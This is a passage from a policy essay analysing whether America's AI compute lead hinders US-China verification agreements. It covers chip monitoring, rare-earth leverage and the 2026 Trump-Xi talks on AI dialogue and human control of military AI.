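With a wide lead, Washington needs to see less of China's compute. Suppose American intelligence found all but 100,000 H100e of it. A covert project with those chips would have about 1/150 of the compute the United States had at the end of 2025. By the earlier formula, it would need 73 months to use up a six-month margin if *a* = 0.5, and 27 months if *a* = 0.3. Washington might then accept what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, in which each side monitors the other with its own satellites and spies, without sending inspectors. However, Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips alone is more than 600,000 H100e.

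Beijing would need to see more, because even a small part of American compute could rival its own. It could find most American data centres fairly easily, since companies build them openly and journalists write about them, but it couldn't see what the chips inside were running. The United States could therefore cheat on a large scale without hiding any buildings. To rule this out, Beijing would want to check what runs inside American data centres, close to the model weights whose theft would wipe out the lead. The larger the lead, the more Washington would lose from a leak and the less likely it would be to agree.

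Beijing would have reasons to keep inspectors away even if it had no secret project. A full declaration of its chips would show how far behind China was, help American officials trace smuggling routes, and give American planners a list of buildings to sabotage. If Beijing refused inspections for these reasons, Washington could easily mistake the refusal for evidence of a secret project, as it did with Iraq.

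A wide lead probably makes it easier for Washington to accept loose monitoring of China, but harder for the two countries to agree on monitoring that satisfies both.

Coe and Vaynman don't think a desire for superiority is enough to prevent a deal, because a strong state should prefer to keep its advantage with as little spending as possible and can demand terms that match its strength. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan accepted this, then gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. China might similarly accept a fixed ratio of compute for some years, but such a ratio would be a poor basis for an agreement meant to last through the 2030s.

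The model also fits AI less well because Coe and Vaynman treat arming as a cost that both sides would like to avoid, but AI companies earn money from the chips they race with. Limits would be worth having mainly for the dangers they prevented, such as an attack on a data centre or AI systems that escape human control. Trump has called AI "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government that believes this will put *S* close to zero, and better inspections won't change its mind.

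Daley expects the leading country to refuse monitoring if it thinks its lead could become permanent. He considers a modest agreement under which each side would declare its largest training runs in advance. This would let both avoid surprises, but it would also weaken the advantage of a country that expected to win outright. Such a deal is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. The measured capability gap of four to eight months looks temporary, but leaders will negotiate based on the gap they believe exists.

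The Cold War offers one rough test of whether a lead makes an agreement less likely. Negotiations to freeze both sides' nuclear missiles failed in 1964, and similar ones produced the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspectors. But the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union in 1964, and the Soviet Union had caught up by 1972. Either change could explain why the later negotiations succeeded, and both probably helped.

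### China's leverage: rare earths

In 2025 China showed that it could also restrict exports. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in motors, missiles and many machines. In April it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for several of these metals. In October it announced much broader rules, which, like the American foreign direct product rules, applied to goods made in other countries.

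Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on their deal lists Chinese promises to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed controls on mineral exports and to stop retaliating against American chip companies. Washington in turn suspended for a year a new rule that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Beijing therefore got an American export control lifted temporarily in exchange for concessions on minerals, not limits on AI.

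Beijing kept much of its leverage. In May 2026 Chinese rare-earth exports were still about 50 percent below their earlier level, according to the technology news site The Next Web. In September the White House still listed restoring shipments to "appropriate levels" as a goal, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The threat of another rare-earth cut-off may have influenced Trump's decision to allow H200 sales about five weeks after the meeting in South Korea, but the timing alone is weak evidence of this, and officials gave other reasons.

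Rare earths also make it harder to extend the lead as IFP recommends, since Beijing can respond to new chip restrictions by holding up mineral exports. This leverage could eventually help the two sides bargain, because each has something the other wants. So far they have mostly used it to get each other's trade restrictions relaxed.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

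After the first meeting, in Beijing, the two governments had not publicly agreed on what AI "guardrails" would cover, and The Next Web reported that the talks produced no signed text. They set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that this excluded advanced chips, AI and export controls. Beijing then confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

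Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent said "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important and proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said American export controls weren't on the agenda for the AI talks, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

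The official accounts of the September talks largely agree. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. (The administration calls AI "super intelligence".) China's commerce ministry listed the same three things, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

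On 26 September, after the summit, Trump told reporters why he didn't want to go further: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more and said some people say two years. Most tests show a lead of only four to eight months. His remark is the clearest evidence that a leading country might see its lead as a reason to avoid monitoring, but he was answering reporters, not turning down a specific Chinese proposal.

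Beijing wasn't publicly asking for limits either. Xi said AI should always remain under human control, but his foreign ministry dismissed American calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering".

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department released its rule on rented chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but the meeting went ahead. According to a report by the state news agency Xinhua in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control.

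The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't act alone in major military operations. This would limit how armed forces use AI, but not how far anyone develops it. VOA found that none of the written statements from the talks mentioned the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

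Chips probably came up in Shenzhen. Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that Trump had taken a "very firm line", according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Trump said he would sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he worried that China would then make its own.

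| Meeting in 2026 | Result on AI | Limit on AI development | Verification standard | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | plan for a dialogue | none announced | none announced | outside the new trade board |
| Washington, September | dialogue and incident channel | none announced | none announced | among Xi's requests, but not on the AI agenda |
| Shenzhen, November | understanding on military use, with no published text | none announced | none announced | H200 remained the limit |

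### What a few months of talks can show

The talks show that new chip restrictions need not stop the two governments from discussing AI, but they show much less about whether the lead prevented a stronger agreement. Trump's remark suggests that it did, though he also opposes AI rules at home, only partly because of China's position. Beijing rejected pacing although it was behind, whereas Daley's reasoning implies that the trailing side should be the one to welcome monitoring. There is only one American government and one size of lead to observe, so nobody can tell what Washington would have done if the two countries had been level.

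The published accounts are also short, and the governments choose what to put in them. After the May summit, the White House mentioned rare earths but China's main account didn't. If Bessent hadn't gone on television, outsiders might not know about the understanding on military AI. So the two sides could have discussed limits or verification in private. They probably didn't get far, since both governments were keen to announce even small results.

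Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides of a nuclear arms deal have to be open to it in principle before it is worth working out how to enforce it, and the same applies to AI. On the public record, the United States and China hadn't reached that stage on AI development by the end of November 2026. But their talks had begun only in May, and six months is a short time in arms control. Negotiations on the missile treaty that Reagan signed in 1987 began in 1980 and broke down in 1983, and American negotiators didn't start to consider more limited inspections until 1986.
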